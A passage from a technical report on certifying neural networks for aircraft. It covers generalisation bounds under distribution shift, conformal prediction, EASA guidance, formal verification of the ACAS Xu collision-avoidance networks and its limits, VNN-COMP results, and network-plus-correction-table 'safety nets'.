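With e = 0.00001 and q = 0.001, the limit is about 0.00101, or about a hundred times e. More testing on familiar inputs would hardly lower it, because even proving that e is zero would only reduce the limit to 0.00100. Reducing q to 0.0001 would bring it to 0.00011. An OOD detector is one way to reduce the share of unfamiliar inputs that reach the network.

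The limit is a worst case, and most networks would probably do better. If this network erred on a tenth of its OOD inputs, its total error would be about 0.00011. But to claim that rate, the applicant would need evidence about inputs that nobody has characterised. The value of q also needs evidence, which has to come from operation. To show that q is below 0.00001, the applicant would need about 300,000 independent inputs from real flights, none of them OOD, and a reliable way to recognise OOD inputs.

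### Attempts to relax the premise

Researchers have developed guarantees that allow the distribution to change. Each of them requires some knowledge of the new distribution.

Domain-adaptation theory limits the error on a new distribution by measuring how far it lies from the old one. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

error on new ≤ error on old + ½d + λ.

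Here d, which is unrelated to the VC dimension above, is a distance between the two distributions that depends on the family of possible networks. The term ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of networks in the family, between how often the two networks disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The term λ is the smallest sum of error on old inputs and error on new inputs that any single network in the family achieves.

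If the error on daylight images is 0.001, ½d between daylight and dusk is 0.05 and λ is 0.002, the error at dusk is at most 0.053. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled dusk images. To estimate λ, they also need correct labels for those images, or they must assume that some network in the family does well on both daylight and dusk images. Either way, they must already have images from the new distribution. A family of large networks usually contains two that agree on nearly all daylight images and disagree on nearly all snowy ones, which puts ½d close to 1 and makes the bound useless.

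Conformal prediction gives a range rather than a single answer. Suppose a network estimates a runway's position. The developers set aside examples for calibration, measure the network's error on each and sort the errors. With 999 examples and a target of 99%, they take the 990th smallest error. If that is four metres, the system reports the network's estimate plus or minus four metres, and this range contains the true position in at least 99% of cases. The guarantee holds for any network and any distribution, provided that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. The 99% is an average over inputs, so the range could miss the true position far more often on short runways. A target of one failure in a billion would require about a billion calibration examples.

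*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, 2019) extends the method to covariate shift. It weights each calibration example by Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of how often such an input occurs in the new distribution to how often it occurs in the old one. The developers need to know this ratio or estimate it well, and the right answer for a given input must not have changed. For an input that the old distribution almost never produces, the ratio is very large and the range becomes infinitely wide. This is sensible, because an infinite range is in effect a refusal to answer. But the range widens this way only if the system assigns the input a very large ratio, so it must first detect that the input is unfamiliar.

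Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that the authority should specify the distribution. It would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, within which the network must still give the right answer. The developer would then verify compliance by sampling. For each test image, a tool called RoMA generates random disturbed versions and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each version. It fits a normal distribution to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and uses it to calculate the probability that confidence in a wrong answer exceeds a set threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

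The evidence for RoMA comes from ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each and are small enough for an exact count. The estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. These results are good evidence for RoMA at moderate failure rates. An estimate of a one-in-a-billion failure rate depends on the far tail of the fitted curve, where Levy and Perl report no comparison. They also note that the guarantee does not hold if the values do not follow a normal distribution.

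Their worked example is an emergency braking system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They note that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the figure. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about seven billion years to collect at ten images a second. They also compare a probability per image with a limit per hour. For a camera that takes ten images a second, the failure probability per image would have to be about 36,000 times lower than 10⁻⁹ to meet the hourly limit.

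The example reports no measured result and divides the accepted risk among three conditions: glare, lens damage and sensor noise. Levy and Perl state that the certificate gives no guarantee for OOD inputs and leave these to monitoring during operation. Their scheme would make an authority state openly how much risk it accepts, which is useful, but it does not address unlisted conditions.

### What EASA asks for

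EASA's concept paper includes generalisation bounds among its objectives, which puts them at step 3 of acceptance. The applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" under objective LM-04 and verify them on the test data under LM-14. MOC-SA-01-8 connects the bounds with the safety assessment. The applicant chooses an error measure that reflects the hazard, adds the gap to the measured error and uses the result to set margins on the required performance. If the margins are too large, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the design of the system around the network. Later processing may also help, such as a filter that combines many frames and discards an isolated wrong one.

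EASA cautions that these errors are "quantities on average". An average of 0.00001 could mean a 1% error rate at one airport that receives a thousandth of the landings and no errors anywhere else. EASA therefore asks applicants to look for regions of the ODD where errors concentrate and to mitigate those errors, for example with limits on use. This helps with regions that the data cover. EASA also regards the link between such probabilities and safety analysis as unsettled, so an applicant can't assume that a valid bound will count as a failure rate.

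EASA's two newer drafts may change these objectives. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period on the 2025 notice closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

EASA asks for tests on unfamiliar inputs. Objective LM-13 covers the robustness of the trained network in adverse conditions, and IMP-10 covers the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware. Both call for edge cases within the ODD, such as snow or fog, and for OOD test cases. LM-13 adds adversarial cases, which are inputs designed to make the network fail. EASA expects formal proofs over sets of inputs to help with LM-13. It doesn't specify how many OOD cases an applicant needs or how to choose them, and it leaves the applicant to define the acceptable level of robustness.

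Developers can at least choose the cases systematically. Galibert and colleagues describe changes to an image at several levels, from pixels to objects, scenes and scenarios. A tester could add noise, put a cone on the apron, move the approach to a desert or have another aircraft cross the runway. For inputs outside the ODD, the right response may be to give no answer, so the test would also exercise the detector and the fallback.

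A single wrong answer in such a test reveals a weakness, which developers can often repair. A series of right answers supports only a narrow conclusion. If a network handles 300 independent snowy images without an error, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on its error rate for snowy images from that source. It gives no bound for the solar farm that looks like a runway, because the snowy images are not a random sample of everything unfamiliar, and no such sample exists. Once developers add the failed images to the training data, the network's success on them is no longer evidence about unfamiliar inputs, and testers have to think of new cases.

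## Formal verification: proofs over a stated set of inputs

Test results depend on where the test inputs came from. Formal verification avoids this dependence because it uses no sample. An engineer states a network f, a set of inputs X and a property P that the output should have, and a program then looks for a proof that

P(f(x)) is true for every x in X.

If the output lacks property P for some input in X, the program should instead find such an input, called a counterexample. For a network that recommends a descent rate, X could be every combination of altitude, speed and distance within stated ranges, and P could be that the rate never exceeds 1,000 feet per minute.

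This statement does not involve a probability distribution, so the proof covers every input in X, whether common, rare or OOD. It gives no guarantee for inputs outside X, even common ones.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and the output

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁).

The rectified linear unit, or relu, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Many networks use it as their non-linear step. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to know how large y can get.

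Interval propagation carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so relu(x₁ − x₂) lies in [0, 1], as does relu(x₂ − x₁). Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2] for y.

This range is correct but too wide, because the two terms can never both be 1. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is smaller, the first term is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁. Both differences lie in [0, 1], so the true range is [0, 1]. An engineer who needs y to stay below 1.5 can prove it by splitting the problem into these two cases, but not from the intervals alone. Interval propagation is sound, meaning it never proves a false claim, but incomplete, because it can fail to prove a true one.

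If both inputs instead range from 0 to 10, the intervals give [0, 20] and the two cases give [0, 10]. 99% of this square lies outside the range of the training data if every training example had inputs between 0 and 1. The bounds still hold everywhere in the square, but they don't show that the network's outputs are correct.

### Tighter bounds, splitting and solvers

Interval propagation is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it. Intervals form boxes, while other shapes, such as zonotopes (boxes whose sides can slant) and polyhedra, fit the true set more closely but take longer to compute. Galibert and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off between precision and the size of network a tool can handle.

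Linear bound propagation, a related method, bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the example, let z = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [−1, 1]. Over that range, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and relu(−z) is at most (1 − z)/2. Adding these bounds cancels z and leaves 1, so y is at most 1. The lines preserve the fact that one term falls as the other rises, which the interval method loses. In a deep network, however, the gaps between the lines and the true function accumulate from layer to layer.

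If the bounds are still too loose to prove P and a quick search finds no counterexample, branch-and-bound divides the problem and computes new bounds for each part. It can cut an input range in half, or treat one ReLU as active (positive input) in one part and inactive in the other. In the example, halving both input ranges gives four small squares, and plain intervals yield [0, 1] on each. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs, so the method is practical only if the bounds rule out most combinations early.

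Solver-based methods translate the whole question into constraints. The weighted sums become linear equations, and the limits of X and the opposite of P become inequalities. A solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. Any such values form a counterexample to P, and if the solver establishes that none exist, it has proved P.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes such a solver, which extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear constraints. Simplex cannot handle ReLUs because their graphs have a kink. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. In the paper's experiments, splitting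 about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough, because the tighter bounds then determined which case applied to each of the others.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises a drone how to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Developers had replaced the system's original lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

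These networks were about ten times larger than any verified before. The table gives the ten properties and the total run times.

| | Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 |
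| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for 1 | – |
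| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near, last advisory "weak right": "strong left" | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

The two failures had different causes. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input on which the network's output differed from the table's, and simulations had already shown signs of it. Property 2 was a requirement that the engineers did not need, and they decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the last advisory, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

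The proofs also cover less than the short descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and almost exactly head-on, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Together, these ranges cover about one forty-millionth of the network's input space. Property 7, the one for which Reluplex found no answer, covers all distances, angles and speeds.

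Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from ACAS Xu research in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Formal verification gives strong guarantees for selected properties, but they say nobody has used it to show that a network agrees with its table on every entry. They pursue that goal with a hybrid of network and table.

### From single answers to whole encounters

All ten properties concern the network's output for a single input, but a collision develops over a sequence of outputs. To prove that aircraft stay apart, engineers must analyse the closed loop, in which the network's advice moves the aircraft and the new position becomes the next input.

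Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the same 45 networks. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions make the task as easy as possible for the system, so better sensors or pilots could not fix a failure that occurs under them.

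Bak and Tran's method works backwards from near mid-air collisions, defined as all states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation. For each group of such states, it calculates where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and runs the networks to check which of those positions would have produced the advisory needed to reach those states. It repeats this second by second until no earlier position remains or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, there is a complete path from a safe start to a near collision. To keep the number of positions finite, Bak and Tran rounded them to a grid before giving them to the networks.

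The search was meant to prove the system safe, but it found near collisions, usually within a minute. These also occurred with the original networks when replayed without rounding. In one, a slow drone got its first advisory too late to escape a fast intruder. In another, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Property 3 could not have revealed these cases because it applies only to a drone flying at 980 feet per second or more.

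Simulation finds these cases much less reliably. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for aircraft at the same altitude and 100 more for aircraft closing vertically. The same-altitude batches averaged about 17 near collisions each. The vertical batches averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. The fastest drone in any simulated near collision flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 964.

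When Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. That is about 590 to 710 knots, faster than an airliner cruises, so the result has little practical value for this prototype, but it shows how a closed-loop proof can determine the limits of an ODD. The proof also holds only for the version with rounded inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the product, probably with a small reduction in performance, but the proof would also have to cover the time between checks.

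### How far the tools have come

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers measure progress in a yearly contest, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost with a time limit for each question. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

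The contest includes the ten ACAS Xu properties. It tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. Three tools answered each question within 116 seconds, including the one about property 7. The next table compares these results with four other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Weights per network | Questions | Answered by the best tool |
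|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component (Collins Aerospace) | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| Indoor objects seen from a slightly moved camera | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 99% |
| Small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

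These percentages do not predict how a tool would do on an applicant's own network. The organisers of the photograph benchmark removed questions that a simple method could prove, so the 80% understates the tools' performance on ordinary images. A percentage can also overstate performance, because a tiny X can make a question easy. In the camera benchmark, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees.

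Tools answered most of the questions about the photograph networks within 100 seconds each, although these networks have 17 or more convolutional layers and well over a few thousand neurons. This refutes the common objection that exact verification becomes intractable beyond that size, which Levy and Perl give as one reason to use statistical methods. They also object that verification requires access to the weights. This is a problem for an applicant who buys a finished network from a supplier that keeps the weights secret, but not for one who trained the network.

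Their first objection rests on a theorem. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of making every clause in a list true, where a clause has a form such as "a or b or not c". Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such list into a network. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression

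1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when at least one of a clause's three terms is true and 0 when none is. A method that verified every network quickly would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Whether such a method exists is the question of P versus NP, which remains open. NP-completeness does not show that the worst case takes exponential time, and it tells an applicant very little about one particular network. The only way to find out whether a tool will finish is to try it.

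A question is usually harder to verify when the input set X is larger. Katz and colleagues measured this on ACAS Xu by asking whether any input within a distance δ of a given input would get different advice. For one such input, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01, 221 seconds with δ = 0.025 and about four hours with δ = 0.1.

### Images and the missing formula

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because the inputs are physical quantities. Engineers can't state the property "the network reports a runway only where there is one" for a set of images, because nobody has a formula for which pixels make up a runway.

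Engineers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a test image x₀ that a person has labelled and prove that every image within a small distance ε gets the same answer:

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f(x) and f(x₀) give the same class.

In one of the contest's benchmarks, ε is 1/255, so each colour value may move one step up or down on the usual scale of 256 levels. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so a single proof can cover up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, different images, far more than any test could. To a person, though, they all look like x₀. Local proofs around 10,000 test images would not cover snow, because it changes pixels by far more than 1/255, or the solar farm that resembles a runway, because its image is far from any labelled image of a runway.

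Robustness is harder to prove for a larger ε, even for networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. Ladner and colleagues include results for these networks on small photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255, the network with proofs for the most images classified 83.5% of test images correctly and had a proof of robustness for 66.0%. With ε = 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. The training that makes proofs easier therefore lowers accuracy, and an applicant would have to show that the exchange makes the aircraft safer.

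Another option is to describe X through a second network that generates images, as the taxiing benchmark does. Its generator produces the view from an aircraft, given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Researchers joined the generator to the network that steers the aircraft, so the combined network has only four inputs. The tools could then prove that its output stays close to a simple linear formula over whole ranges of position and heading. This covers much larger changes than one step per pixel, but X includes only images that the generator can produce, which may leave out conditions such as snow.

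Some properties don't depend on what the image shows. An engineer could try to prove that a steering command never exceeds ten degrees for any possible image, including snow, the solar farm and random noise. Such a proof would cover all OOD inputs to the camera, but a line of conventional code that limits the command to ten degrees gives the same guarantee with less work. Neither method prevents wrong commands within that limit.

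### The network in the proof and the network on board

Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add a network's terms in a different order from the processor on the aircraft and get a slightly different output. This does not matter if the proven property holds by a large enough margin, but a property that holds only narrowly in exact arithmetic may be false of the network on the aircraft.

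Rounding also affects the verification tools. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error regularly and reset the calculation when it exceeded 10⁻⁶, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness. Some current tools handle rounding better. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, accounts for it when running on an ordinary processor.

The contest's organisers faced the same problem. They used to accept counterexamples that violated a constraint by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if, when run with a fixed version of the software, it meets the original constraints exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still change with the details of the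 calculation.

Verification tools can also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 contest, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, NeuralSAT in fourth place gave 94, and an early version of Agate gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The contest includes problems with known answers to expose such errors, among them 3-SAT problems turned into networks. An applicant who relies on a tool's verdict of "proved" would need evidence that the tool is right. The organisers eventually want every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, which would greatly reduce how much code an authority has to trust.

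### What EASA and DO-333 recognise

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some reviews and tests of conventional software with formal analysis. It counts an analysis as formal only if the analysis is sound, so applicants using it for networks would also face the questions about rounding and tool errors. DO-333 deals with requirements and code that people wrote. It can support a proof that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but it gives no guidance on which properties learned weights should have.

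For the weights, EASA's guidance names formal methods as a possible means, which places them at step 3 of acceptance. Under objective LM-13, on robustness in adverse conditions, EASA expects them to be "promising" but finds that in current research they appear "limited to local evaluations". It also suggests a more modest use, in which a solver searches for inputs that make the network fail and the developers add them to the training data. This can improve a network even if no proof succeeds.

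Galibert and colleagues also found that most of the robustness properties that tools can verify are local, except in networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu results support this exception. Those networks take five physical quantities as inputs, so X can be the entire ODD, and conventional software can check in flight that each input lies within it. For networks that process camera images, verification is still largely local. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining formal methods with statistical tests, which cover more of the input space but prove less about each part of it.

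EASA gives proofs a second role after training. Developers convert the finished network to run on the aircraft's computer, often with simpler arithmetic such as fixed-point numbers. Objective IMP-06 requires the applicant to verify that no step of this conversion has adversely altered the network's properties. EASA expects "specific verification methods" to be necessary and names formal methods as its example. The applicant first lists the properties to preserve and sets a tolerance ε. The strongest version of the claim is then

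|f_trained(x) − f_deployed(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

This property doesn't require a formula for a runway, because it compares two networks with each other instead of comparing one with the truth. X could be every image the camera can produce, including unfamiliar ones. The proof is difficult to compute because the tool has to analyze both networks at once. When Katz and colleagues posed a similar question with two copies of one network, they could answer it only for small networks. The contest's new format for stating problems, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows properties that involve several networks, so future contests could measure progress on this task directly. A successful proof would let the applicant apply evidence about the trained network to the one on board, but it would not rule out errors that both networks make, such as mistaking a solar farm for a runway.

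## Networks checked in full against a reference table

Proofs about camera images are limited because nobody has a formula for the right answer, but some functions come with a complete list of right answers. Developers can train a network to reproduce such a list, compare its output with every entry, and store corrections for the entries it gets wrong. The network and its correction table together are known as a safety net. This system is guaranteed, without relying on probability, to give the listed answer for every entry.

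### The table and why engineers compress it

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is the main example. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory leads to new positions with known probabilities, and calculated a score for each advisory in each situation. Some versions choose the advisory with the highest score, while others store penalties and choose the lowest.

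*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table that originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing points where the scores vary smoothly left 120 million points with five scores each. This was still far too large for older avionics computers, which need something below about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A neural network was small enough but did not reproduce the table exactly. Where the table's advisory was a turn, the network gave the same advisory 90–94% of the time, compared with only 72–74% when trained with an ordinary squared-error cost function.

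A network's departures from the table aren't necessarily harmful. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. Adding a safety net loses such improvements, but it lets engineers check the system's behaviour entry by entry.

### Building one and asking it a question

Developers build a safety net in four steps:

1. They train the network on the whole table and hold nothing back for testing. Memorising the training data is normally a fault, but here it is the aim.
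2. They run the finished network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. They store each entry the network gets wrong, with the table's advisory, in the correction table.
4. They check that no input is left without an answer. DLR's *SafetyNet Manifest*, a file format from the German Aerospace Center, requires that every allowed input belong to exactly one network and its correction table, and that the correction table determine which of the two answers.

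A poor network makes the correction table larger but doesn't make the system less correct.

Suppose an intruder is 4,300 feet away at a bearing of 20°, its heading differs from the drone's by 170°, the closest approach is 12 seconds away, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". In the simplified system HCAS, the nearest grid values are 4,000 feet, 18°, 171° and 10 seconds. The system selects the network and correction table for 10 seconds and "clear of conflict", then looks up the other three values in the correction table. If it finds an entry, it issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network on the rounded values and issues the advisory with the highest score.

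### Two designs

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the input space into boxes with table entries at the corners and tried to prove that the network behaves correctly throughout each box. The verification tool DeepPoly settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and the slower solvers Reluplex and Planet took another 48 to 63 hours for the rest. The correction table covers every box that remained unproven.

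To keep the number of boxes at 304,000, they considered only aircraft at the same altitude and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the drone and 414 for the intruder. They argue that this is usually the worst case, but acknowledge that a real safety net would have to cover all speeds. That would take 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, checking them all on the same computer would be slow but possible, taking the solvers eight to ten months.

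*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that stores individual points instead of boxes. Christensen and colleagues studied this version systematically in 2026 on two open-source systems, HCAS and VCAS. HCAS recommends turns, and VCAS recommends climbs and descents. Both are simplified imitations of early ACAS X versions, which Julian and Kochenderfer published with *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) because parts of ACAS X were not public.

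| | Damour and colleagues | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of checking | 304,000 boxes | 2,151,680 points | 36,481,185 points |
| Networks | – | 40 | 9 |
| Agreement with the table before correction | 95.4–95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 122–218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 39–162 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The percentages imply about 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues report that total size falls by almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS, to 4.76 MiB, and by more than one order of magnitude for VCAS, to 222.83 MiB. They compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that the real ACAS X needs, but the networks reproduce the much smaller HCAS and VCAS tables. At five four-byte scores per point, the HCAS table would take about 41 MiB, so the reduction is closer to a factor of nine. For VCAS, the factor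 is between five and six.

Even that is generous, because the final networks learn only which advisory is best, not the scores. A plain list of advisories at one byte per point would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the corresponding safety net. A more compact file format could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than the VCAS list, but the HCAS networks alone are larger than the HCAS list. The experiment therefore shows that the method works, but gives little indication of how much memory it would save in a real product. Christensen and colleagues warn against reading the sizes they report as estimates for certified ACAS X, whose full range of conditions would need about 1.2 billion points for each horizontal subsystem instead of 53,792.

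### Between the grid points

The claim of fully correct output applies only to grid points, and a real encounter almost never falls exactly on one. Christensen and colleagues therefore round the inputs to grid points, as in the example above, so that the network only receives inputs that the developers have checked. Without rounding, the network could receive a distance of 4,300 feet, where nobody has checked its output, and it could be wrong there even if it is correct at 4,000 and 5,000 feet.

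The system rounds each encounter to a point on the table's grid, so it gives the table's answer to a slightly different encounter. The HCAS grid is fine at close range and coarse further out, so rounding can change the distance by up to 4,000 feet and the time to closest approach by up to ten seconds. The comparison with the table does not test whether the grid points are close enough together for this to be safe.

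The box check covers the continuous region between the points, so it needs no rounding. For each box, it requires that

{advisories the network gives anywhere in the box} ⊆ {advisories the table gives at the corners}.

In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, and the network must give that one. In the other 13%, any advisory found at a corner passes. If one corner has "strong left" and another has "strong right", a network could give "strong right" beside the "strong left" corner and still pass. The box check is lenient where the table's advisory changes. The grid check is exact at every grid point but depends on rounding everywhere else.

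Christensen and colleagues call rounding a deliberate departure from the original tables, which they say interpolate scores between points. Julian and colleagues instead describe a lookup of the nearest point, so for an exactly known position the two methods agree. The more important difference concerns uncertain measurements. ACAS Xu represents the uncertainty by several possible states sᵢ with weights bᵢ and chooses the advisory a with the highest weighted score

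Σ bᵢ Q(sᵢ, a).

Suppose the first state has a weight of 0.6, with scores of 10 for "clear of conflict" and 9 for "weak left". The second has a weight of 0.4, with scores of 0 and 8. The weighted totals are 6.0 for "clear of conflict" and 8.6 for "weak left", so the system turns left, although the more likely state alone favours no turn. A safety net that stores only the best advisory for each state cannot make this calculation, nor can it combine scores for several intruders as ACAS Xu does. Networks that output scores could do both, but checking only the best advisory would not guarantee that the sums are correct.

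### Beyond the edge of the table

Even an input far outside the table has a nearest grid point. The HCAS grid ends at 56,000 feet, so rounding alone would treat an intruder at 80,000 feet as if it were at 56,000. Christensen and colleagues therefore rely on range checks, which compare each input with the stated limits, and leave the surrounding system to handle any input that fails.

HCAS also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A range check on speed would reject nearly every real encounter, so a usable system needs the larger grid. Range checks also can't detect a faulty sensor that reports a plausible but wrong distance, and the safety net would then give the correct answer for the reported distance instead of the actual one.

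### Why unfamiliar inputs stop mattering

Within the grid, the method removes the OOD problem. Let e(x) be 1 if the system's answer at grid point x differs from the table's, and 0 if it matches. If inputs occur with probabilities P(x), the error rate is

Σ P(x) e(x).

Every e(x) is 0 after correction, so the sum is 0 whatever the probabilities are. The guarantee is the same for rare encounters as for common ones, and a change in traffic patterns doesn't affect it. The developers don't need to know the training distribution, because they have enumerated the inputs and know the right answer to each.

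In these checks, a "right" output is one identical to the table's, and the table can be wrong. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the ten ACAS Xu properties on the tables themselves and found violations of properties 1, 2, 5 and 7. Katz and colleagues had proved property 5, which requires a strong right turn when an intruder approaches closely from the left, for one network. The tables violate it when the previous advisory was a weak or strong right turn. A safety net would reproduce these violations. The violations may come from faults in the tables or, as with property 2 in the earlier networks, from unnecessary requirements.

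Boniol and colleagues also question whether the network is necessary. A binary decision diagram represents a table as a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input and stores identical branches only once. Converting the five tables to diagrams reduced each from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and a test of the generated code on every entry confirmed that no advisory changed. Like the 2026 safety nets, the diagrams omit the scores and so handle only one intruder. But they are a strong option wherever they fit in memory, because an applicant who used them would have no learned component to certify.

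The same paper reports much lower agreement for uncorrected networks, with five of the older ACAS Xu networks matching only 57–70% of the entries that call for a turn. Part of the gap probably comes from a change of tables, since the five tables in this test have about 449 million entries and the one described in 2018 had 120 million.

### Why the method does not extend to cameras

There are about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, so no computer could try them all. Rounding does not help because, as Bak and Tran note, it works only when the number of possible inputs is small. Even a black-and-white thumbnail of 8 by 8 pixels, which is too coarse to show most runways, has 2⁶⁴ versions, and checking a million of them per second would take about 585,000 years.

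The missing answers are a more basic obstacle. The ACAS Xu scores come from a calculation that covers every state, but a person has to label the runway's position in each image, and many possible images, such as random noise, have no correct label. A developer could still use a safety net for a later stage, such as one that turns an estimated position into a steering command. The guarantee would then not cover the camera network, and the safety net would not detect an error in the estimated position.

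### A claim of compliance and an approval

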